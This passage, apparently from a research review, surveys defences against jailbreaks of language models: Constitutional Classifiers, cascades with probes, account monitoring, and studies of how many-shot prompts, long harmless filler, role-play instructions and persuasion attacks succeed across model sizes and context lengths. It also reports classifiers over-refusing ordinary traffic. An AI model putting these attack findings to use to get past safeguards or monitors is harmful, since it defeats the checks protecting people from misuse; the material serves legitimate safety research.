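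Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of classifiers as a defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests of both kinds and replies to them. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate further attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. They also trained the classifiers on harmless text from contractors, as examples of ordinary use.

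The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Training minimises

λ × L_text + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight.

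A single high estimate can cut off a harmless reply. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replaced each estimate with the highest so far. If the estimates for a harmless reply are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third counts as 0.7, so the loss penalises the false alarm again at every later token.

Two hundred demonstrations in the prompt can change what the model writes, but if an output classifier's only input is the reply, they cannot change how it classifies a given reply. To get past the classifier, the attack would have to produce a reply that is useful to the attacker but looks harmless, and plain demonstrations do nothing to disguise a reply.

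### Tests with human attackers

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks. The participants knew the design of the defence and tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

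None of the 113 reports met that standard, although nine included answers to more than six questions. The successful attacks did not include many-shot jailbreaking, which works on unguarded models even when the text is openly harmful. Its absence supports the idea that classifiers stop attacks that use demonstrations, but a measured success rate for many-shot prompts would be better evidence.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about a system that people would want to use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Such gaps did appear, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question.

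Sharma and colleagues use the stricter standard because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps. If a project had ten steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be only 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't get missing answers from other sources.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% applies to a selected set of strong attacks. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations,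 a difference that could be due to chance.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants which answers were good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

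### Cheaper classifiers that also read the prompt

An output classifier can miss a reply whose meaning is clear only to someone who has read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The checks then needed 50% more computation, so the researchers also looked for ways to reduce it.

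One design was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra computation because it computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

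Red-teamers attacked each version, again with eight questions. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Cost of the checks (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
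| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in security. Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust, but it was tested with far fewer attempts than the first and still had one high-risk jailbreak. If the two systems were equally easy to break, their 14 combined jailbreaks would still split at least this favourably to the newer one about 15% of the time. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between some of the tests. The three newer systems together had eight jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. This is somewhat better evidence that reading the prompt and reply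 together helps.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier study. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came from differences between the studies rather than the new design.

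An exchange classifier reads the same harmful demonstrations as the model it protects. The demonstrations should make a many-shot prompt easy to recognise, but the classifier is itself a language model and might learn from them. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, while Anil and colleagues' longest attacks ran to nearly 70,000, so the probe experiments can't show whether this happens with very long prompts.

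### What a small false-positive rate means for ordinary users

Attempts to get dangerous help are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The first two rates below are the refusal figures from the two Anthropic studies, and the third is a round number for comparison.

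| Share of harmless conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Share of all flags that are correct | Wrong flags for someone with ten conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% | One every 200 days |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% | One every 26 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | One every 10 days |

The third column depends heavily on the invented number of dangerous conversations. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, about 66% of the flags in the first row would be correct, but the number of harmless conversations flagged would hardly change.

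At 0.05%, most people would seldom notice the classifier. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrong refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher might run into it regularly.

The cascade can use a first stage with many false alarms because its flags only trigger a second check. If the 5.5% of conversations flagged by the probe were refused instead, someone who had ten conversations a day would get a refusal about every two days.

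### Attackers who know about the defence

Most published defences do much worse against attacks designed to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with automated searches and a contest of more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. On the cases used to compare the two approaches, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all.

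Four of the 12 defences were filters, and the search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. These results don't transfer directly to Constitutional Classifiers, because the filters were mostly small models for detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

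Another of the defences repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, much like the closing reminder in Anil and colleagues' warning. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. This was also a test of prompt injection, but the result is a reason for caution about defences such as SafeEnd, which rely on text at the end of the prompt.

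A high blocking rate for a known attack has the same limitation. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The fix was important because that technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the model, but the figure covers only that technique.

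### How much effort current safeguards demand

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with plenty of resources could beat a defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past every system it tested, and it also measures how long this takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the two systems behind the 40-fold increase in effort, which were released six months apart. The earlier one took ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public, and the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

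Protection is much weaker for harms other than biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. A classifier trained on weapons questions gives no protection against a many-shot prompt that asks for help with fraud.

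In a public contest, more capable models were not much harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI and Davies attribute most of the progress in robustness to companies' investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers. These findings cover models released up to October 2025.

### Monitoring accounts

Attackers usually need many attempts to get past a strong classifier, and a company can look for those attempts. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attack that took months to develop beat the strongest deployed classifiers, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

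Counting flags per account greatly reduces false positives if the errors are independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about one in 5,800 harmless users with 1,000 conversations each would get five or more flags, while an attacker might get hundreds. In practice the errors cluster, because a toxicologist asks similar questions every day, so a person should review an account before the company closes it.

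Monitoring can also use less precise methods than blocking. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after replying. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If flags triggered refusals, that rate would produce many wrong ones, but here each flag comes with a priority score that helps people decide what to review first.

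Self-assessment may be particularly vulnerable to demonstrations, because a many-shot prompt that gets the model to comply might also affect the model's assessment. A separate classifier that receives only the reply avoids this problem.

Some business customers don't let a model's developer keep their conversations, which makes it hard for the developer to see patterns across requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for such patterns while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. The system has been in public testing since November 2026.

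Account monitoring is least useful against an attack that works the first time. Someone who has perfected a set of demonstrations on another model might need only one query, so the classifiers would have to catch it. Companies therefore combine several methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a restricted environment), blocking and monitoring.

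### When the weights are public

All the defences in this section depend on whoever runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use them for its own customers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, classifiers and length limits. The developer also has no accounts to monitor and cannot fix a jailbreak in copies already downloaded. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

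## What happens in larger models and longer contexts

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, context window length and safety training, so a change in attack success between two releases has at least three possible causes. In 2023, Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 81% of AdvBench requests with 20 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on the later GPT-4o and measured a success rate of 10.1%. Different judges and demonstrations may explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell whether size, training or a filter made the difference.

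Experiments that vary one factor at a time have had mixed results. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful demonstrations, but the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family resisted very long attacks best. In some models, long stretches of harmless text also made a jailbreak instruction more effective.

### Size within one family

The best way to isolate the effect of model size is to compare models that one developer trained in much the same way. Anil and colleagues did this with five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts. All five had gone through reinforcement learning. For each model, they fitted the power law relating the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers to the number of demonstrations.

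The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so each doubling of the number of demonstrations affected them more, and they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Larger models also learn harmless tasks faster from examples, so the weakness seems to come with a useful ability. Anil and colleagues therefore expect the attack to work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that preserves this ability.

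An invented example shows how a short test could rank two models wrongly. Suppose *C* is 10 and *α* is 0.3 for a small model, *C* is 20 and *α* is 0.4 for a large one, and *K* is zero for both. After 100 demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood is 2.5 for the small model and 3.2 for the large one, so the large model looks safer. The two curves cross at 1,024 demonstrations. The large model's value falls to 1 after about 1,800 demonstrations, and the small model's after about 2,150.

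The Claude comparison is the clearest evidence on the effect of model size, but it covers only one company's models from 2023 and measures probabilities instead of successful attacks. The trend held on many tasks but not all.

Larger models may also need more safety training. Arora and colleagues found that fine-tuning took effect more slowly in larger models, but the largest one they trained had only 114 million parameters. They compared versions with and without safety training for only one real model, which had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the slowdown persists at realistic sizes.

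### Why comparisons between companies cannot isolate size

Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks on two small open models and two commercial ones. The many-shot prompts contained 32 harmful demonstrations, while Crescendo and X-Teaming are conversations that develop over several turns. The success rates with no defence, in per cent, were:

| Attack and requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
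|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8 | 43.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0 | 48.8 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | 60.0 | 42.0 | 89.3 | 36.4 |
| X-Teaming, AdvBench | 88.0 | 47.5 | 96.2 | 95.7 |

The top two rows are weak evidence that large models resist demonstrations better, which would contradict the Claude results. The Llama and Qwen models are almost the same size, but their rates differ by 24 points or more, so differences in training data or safety training can produce large gaps between models of similar size. The companies have not published the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and filters on a commercial service may block some attacks before the model responds. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study for that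 reason.

The other rows make size an even less likely explanation. Both multi-turn attacks, which rely on gradual persuasion, succeeded on nearly all of the AdvBench requests. GPT-4o should have resisted them too if it resisted harmful demonstrations because larger models are more robust in general. More plausibly, OpenAI and Google trained their models, or built filters, specifically against long runs of harmful examples. Capable models may also find 32 harmful exchanges in a row easier to recognise as an attack than gradual persuasion.

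The rates of about 10% are hard to interpret. They hardly vary between the two commercial models or between the two sets of requests, and a stronger version of the many-shot attack raised them by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues do not report how often these models complied without demonstrations. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 complied with 11% of HarmBench requests without an attack, so demonstrations may have added little or nothing to GPT-4o's rate on those requests. This explains the AdvBench rate less well, because GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests without an attack.

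### Success does not rise steadily with length

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on prompt length. They tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt had an opening instruction, a long run of examples and a final harmful request. They chose 50 final requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o all refused when asked directly. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

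They tried three opening instructions. An ordinary instruction described the model as a helpful chatbot, and the other two were jailbreak instructions, one of them based on role-play. With the ordinary instruction and harmful examples, the success rates in per cent were:

| Model | 64 examples (16,000 tokens) | 128 (32,000) | 256 (64,000) | 512 (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 92.0 |
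| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 78.0 |

All six models refused almost every request with up to 128 examples, and only Qwen2.5 7B reached a 10% attack success rate at 256. Doubling the examples again to 512 raised the rate by 82 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and by 74 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 2.0's rate rose much more gradually, over several doublings.

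Kim and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, which can hide a gradual change until a harmful answer becomes more likely than the refusal. But that alone is unlikely to explain why most of the 50 requests began to succeed within the same doubling. The jump also came at the longest prompt these models support, where a model may have trouble using its context well. To reach that length with the Qwen models, the researchers had to extend the range of token positions the models can handle.

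Results from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro give some support to this explanation. Its context window was at least a million tokens, so 128,000 was far below its limit. Kim and colleagues switched off its filters and found no sudden jump in attack success at that length. Attacks with four harmful examples succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 21% for 256 examples and 31% for 512.

The jailbreak instructions produced a different pattern. With the role-play instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with about 3% of requests when given no examples and about half when given two. The rate was 5% or less from 8 to 256 examples, then rose to 88% at 512. Kim and colleagues call these phases an initial weak point, a degradation phase and a rebound. The initial weak point did not appear with the ordinary instruction, so it seems to depend on combining examples with a jailbreak instruction.

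### Why size helped in one family and not in the other

At the full length, model size had opposite effects in the two families. Attack success fell from 92% to 4% between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5, but rose from 0% to 78% between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. It changed in the same directions with the role-play instruction.

The Llama result held for other sets of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues built six long prompts that each covered one subject, such as privacy or cybersecurity. The attack's success rate with these prompts was between 43% and 100% on Llama 3.1 70B, but never above 2% on the 8-billion-parameter version. On Qwen2.5 72B, it never exceeded 8%. The Qwen trend is less regular for small models, since the success rate levelled off near 40% on a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

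A larger model might become more vulnerable because it learns better from examples, or less vulnerable because it keeps track of its instructions better in a long text. If both effects exist, either could be stronger, depending on how the developer trains the model for long contexts and refusals. This is a guess, but it would explain how Anil and colleagues' finding could hold for Claude and Llama but not for Qwen.

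The prompt format might also explain part of the difference in Llama. Kim and colleagues labelled the user and assistant turns in plain text, whereas Llama's own format uses special tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery had found that substitute markers made the attack fail almost completely on harmful questions with Llama 3.1 8B, and suspected that a larger model would recognise the substitutes more easily. If so, the 8B model may have scored zero partly because it did not process the examples as a conversation.

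That could also help to explain why two studies of the same models conflict. With 32 demonstrations and an ordinary instruction, Kim and colleagues measured a success rate of zero on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while Chen and colleagues measured 63.5% and 39.5%. The studies also used different requests, demonstrations and judges. Kim and colleagues selected requests that the models already refused, which would lower the rate but seems unlikely to lower it to zero. Differences in set-up can therefore affect the success rate more than a tenfold difference in model size.

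### Length and number of examples

A longer many-shot prompt normally contains more demonstrations, so length and number increase together. Kim and colleagues separated them by making sets of short, medium and long examples. The next table shows the success of 128 harmful demonstrations, with the role-play instruction in front:

| Total length of 128 demonstrations | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
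|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 tokens | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| About 32,000 tokens | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| About 128,000 tokens | 92.0 | 88.3 |

Success on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 92% even though the number of demonstrations stayed the same. At the full length, the number of demonstrations also made little difference on Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rate was 88% with 128 demonstrations, 85% with 512 and 80% with 2,048. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that the number of demonstrations mostly affects when success starts to decline.

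Llama's 68% success rate with the shortest prompts doesn't fit such a simple rule, because success fell and then rose again as the examples got longer. Longer examples also contain more detailed answers, so the experiment varies content as well as length. Still, these results are a good reason to report the number of tokens as well as the number of shots. A test with 256 short demonstrations may use only a small part of a model's context window.

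### Harmless and meaningless filler

The most surprising results come from prompts that contained no harmful examples. Kim and colleagues filled the context with ordinary questions and answers, essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, or the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder. They kept the role-play instruction and the harmful final request. At about 128,000 tokens, the success rates in per cent were:

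| What filled the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 87 | 4 | 0 | 85 |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 50 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Varied harmless examples | 71 | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8 | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10 | 3 | 4 | 76 |
| Essays | 68 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Meaningless prose | 18 | 7 | 5 | 95 |

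For Llama 3.1 70B, meaningless prose was more effective than harmful examples, and a repeated harmless exchange was about as effective. Harmless text also did better than harmful examples at some shorter lengths. The main set of harmful examples never got Llama 3.1 8B above 10%, while every other filler in the table reached between 22% and 44% at some length.

Content mattered too. All seven prompts were about equally long, yet success ranged from 8% to 87% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 15% to 95% on Llama 3.1 70B, so the claim that length is the primary factor is too strong for these two models. It does not describe Qwen2.5 72B or Llama 3.1 8B well either, because both mostly kept refusing at the full length, whatever the prompt contained.

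Every filler test also included the role-play jailbreak. Without filler, that instruction succeeded on about 2% or 3% of requests with the two Llama 3.1 models, so the added text greatly increased its effect at some lengths. But the experiments don't show whether a long harmless document weakens refusals without a jailbreak instruction, because none of them put the same filler after the ordinary instruction. That test would show whether companies need to worry about people who paste in a long report and then ask a question, or only about people who are already attacking the model.

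### Is it still in-context learning?

Kim and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaking must involve something beyond in-context learning, because essays and meaningless prose also have an effect, even though they don't teach the model a harmful pattern. Their evidence supports this for the Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B, at least when the prompt also contains a jailbreak instruction.

In-context learning may still explain the effect of harmless questions and answers. They show an assistant that answers every question, and a model might pick up that pattern and apply it to a harmful request. Kim and colleagues suggest a general tendency of this kind. An essay contains no questions for an assistant to answer, so its effect needs another explanation. Safety training may use mostly short conversations, making refusals less reliable when the input looks very different from them. Text between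 a jailbreak instruction and a harmful request may also make the instruction harder to recognise as a jailbreak.

Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as the in-context learning account predicts, giving harmful answers after harmful examples but not after harmless ones. Instruction training, which includes safety training, made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Two separate processes therefore seem to be involved, with the ability to copy harmful patterns coming from pretraining and the vulnerability to harmless examples coming from instruction training.

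Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro fit the older account better. With the longest prompts, varied harmful examples succeeded on 31% of requests, compared with 3% for a repeated harmless example and less than 1% for either a repeated harmful example or essays. Harmful content made a large difference at long lengths in these results, although Kim and colleagues describe Gemini's pattern as similar to that of the open models.

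Other work also suggests that the content of the examples matters. When the examples in Anil and colleagues' prompts all covered one subject, the prompts often failed on other subjects. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied subjects, but they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that examples may work better when a model has not seen anything like them before.

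Long prompts can probably weaken refusals both by giving the model a harmful pattern to follow and by being a kind of input on which its safety training works less well. A filter that looks for harmful examples would miss a prompt padded with harmless text. A classifier that reads the final request or the reply could still catch the attack, because those remain harmful whatever comes before them.

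### Safety training can outweigh capability

Studies of attacks in which a second language model writes the prompts provide much better data on capability than the many-shot studies do. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and ran them against 29 targets. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

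The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Attackers did well when they scored at least as high as the target, and much worse when the target scored higher. Attack success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks depend on persuasion.

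The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B did not follow the trend and were far more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was prone to over-refusal and that Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models were more capable but followed the trend. Size alone cannot explain this, because the Llama 2 models were all robust despite ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The better explanation is that Meta changed its safety training.

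For most other models, the success rate depends on the gap between the two exam scores. If logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the median trend is approximately

logit(success) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models, assuming a human would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives a success rate of 82% against a model that scores 70%, 31% against one that scores the same as the human, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that people will become less effective attackers as models improve.

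The forecast deserves some scepticism. An exam score is a rough measure of how well a person can find a jailbreak, and people can learn from one success and share it with others. They can also use models for help, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that each new open model could increase the danger to systems already in use. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people worked independently, and at least one of them broke each defence. In the contest that Davies described, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, which is evidence against a close link between exam scores and safety.

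These results may not carry over to demonstrations. PAIR and Crescendo need an attacker model capable enough to persuade the target, while anyone can paste in a fixed list of demonstrations. A more capable target may resist persuasion better but also learn faster from examples, so greater capability could protect it from PAIR and Crescendo while making it more vulnerable to demonstrations.

### Whether defences keep up

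Attackers and defenders can both use more computing power, so it matters which side gains more from each increase. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured this by varying the number of steps in an attack and the number of rounds of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. Without this training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When trained this way, they needed fewer examples than smaller models to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

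At the sizes tested, the attacker had the advantage, because the attack success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation. On one task, spam detection, an attacker could keep the success rate constant while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. If, for example, the attacker's computation had to grow only as the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

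The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough and well-trained model could eventually require more computation than defending it. This extrapolates beyond the model sizes in the study, and it depends on developers continuing to train against attacks.

A more recent comparison, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), found a smaller benefit from size in versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger versions took more computation, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not improve to the same extent, and the benefit varied between types of attack. Part of the extra computation can come from running a larger model, and it protects the model only if attackers lack the resources for it.

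Attackers who use demonstrations put extra computation mainly into longer prompts, and a company can limit prompt length. There is less evidence on whether defences scale. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning flattened the effect of demonstrations in a model with 8 billion parameters, but they did not repeat it on larger models. SafeEnd, the single refusal added after the request, worked on both small open models and large commercial ones, but nobody has tested it at the full length of a modern context window.

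A successful attack is also more useful to the attacker when the model is more capable. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks degrade the answers of stronger Claude models less than those of weaker ones. The loss was greatest on tasks that require a lot of reasoning and smaller on those that mainly require recalling facts. They advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. A large model that resists most attacks could therefore still be more dangerous than a small one that resists few, because its harmful answers would be much more useful.

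### What is known about current models

Recent results suggest that plain demonstrations work much less well on the strongest commercial models than they did in 2023, but few measure long prompts directly. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, short, fixed sets of examples seem to have done very little against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but that is weak evidence about how well hundreds of demonstrations would work. According to *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), existing long-context attacks "may become ineffective in frontier models", although context more relevant to the request can still increase the risk.

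Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, of which Mythos has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app improved its behaviour in both cases. The card's table of contents lists single-turn, multi-turn and prompt-injection tests but not many-shot jailbreaking, and its only heading about long context concerns the model's abilities.

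OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the improvement extends to "longer trajectories". A trajectory is the full sequence of a model's messages and actions during a task, so the improvement may well extend to long prompts. But a long task is a different test from a prompt filled with invented dialogues, and OpenAI does not single out demonstrations in its statement. In an update to its alignment results, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Earlier models behaved very differently in one such setting, when the prompt was close to the limit of the context window.

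Zhang and colleagues found that a dozen demonstrations can still strengthen another attack on the slightly older GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their results don't show how well a long list of plain demonstrations would work on these models.

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, complied with 12.1% of requests after 256 demonstrations. That model dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer open models. Testing open models is particularly important because people can run them without the filters that protect a commercial service. A good test would increase the prompt length up to the model's limit and compare harmful demonstrations with harmless text of the same length, with and without a jailbreak instruction. It would also report how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly at each length, since a model that handles long contexts poorly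 may fail to refuse for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.
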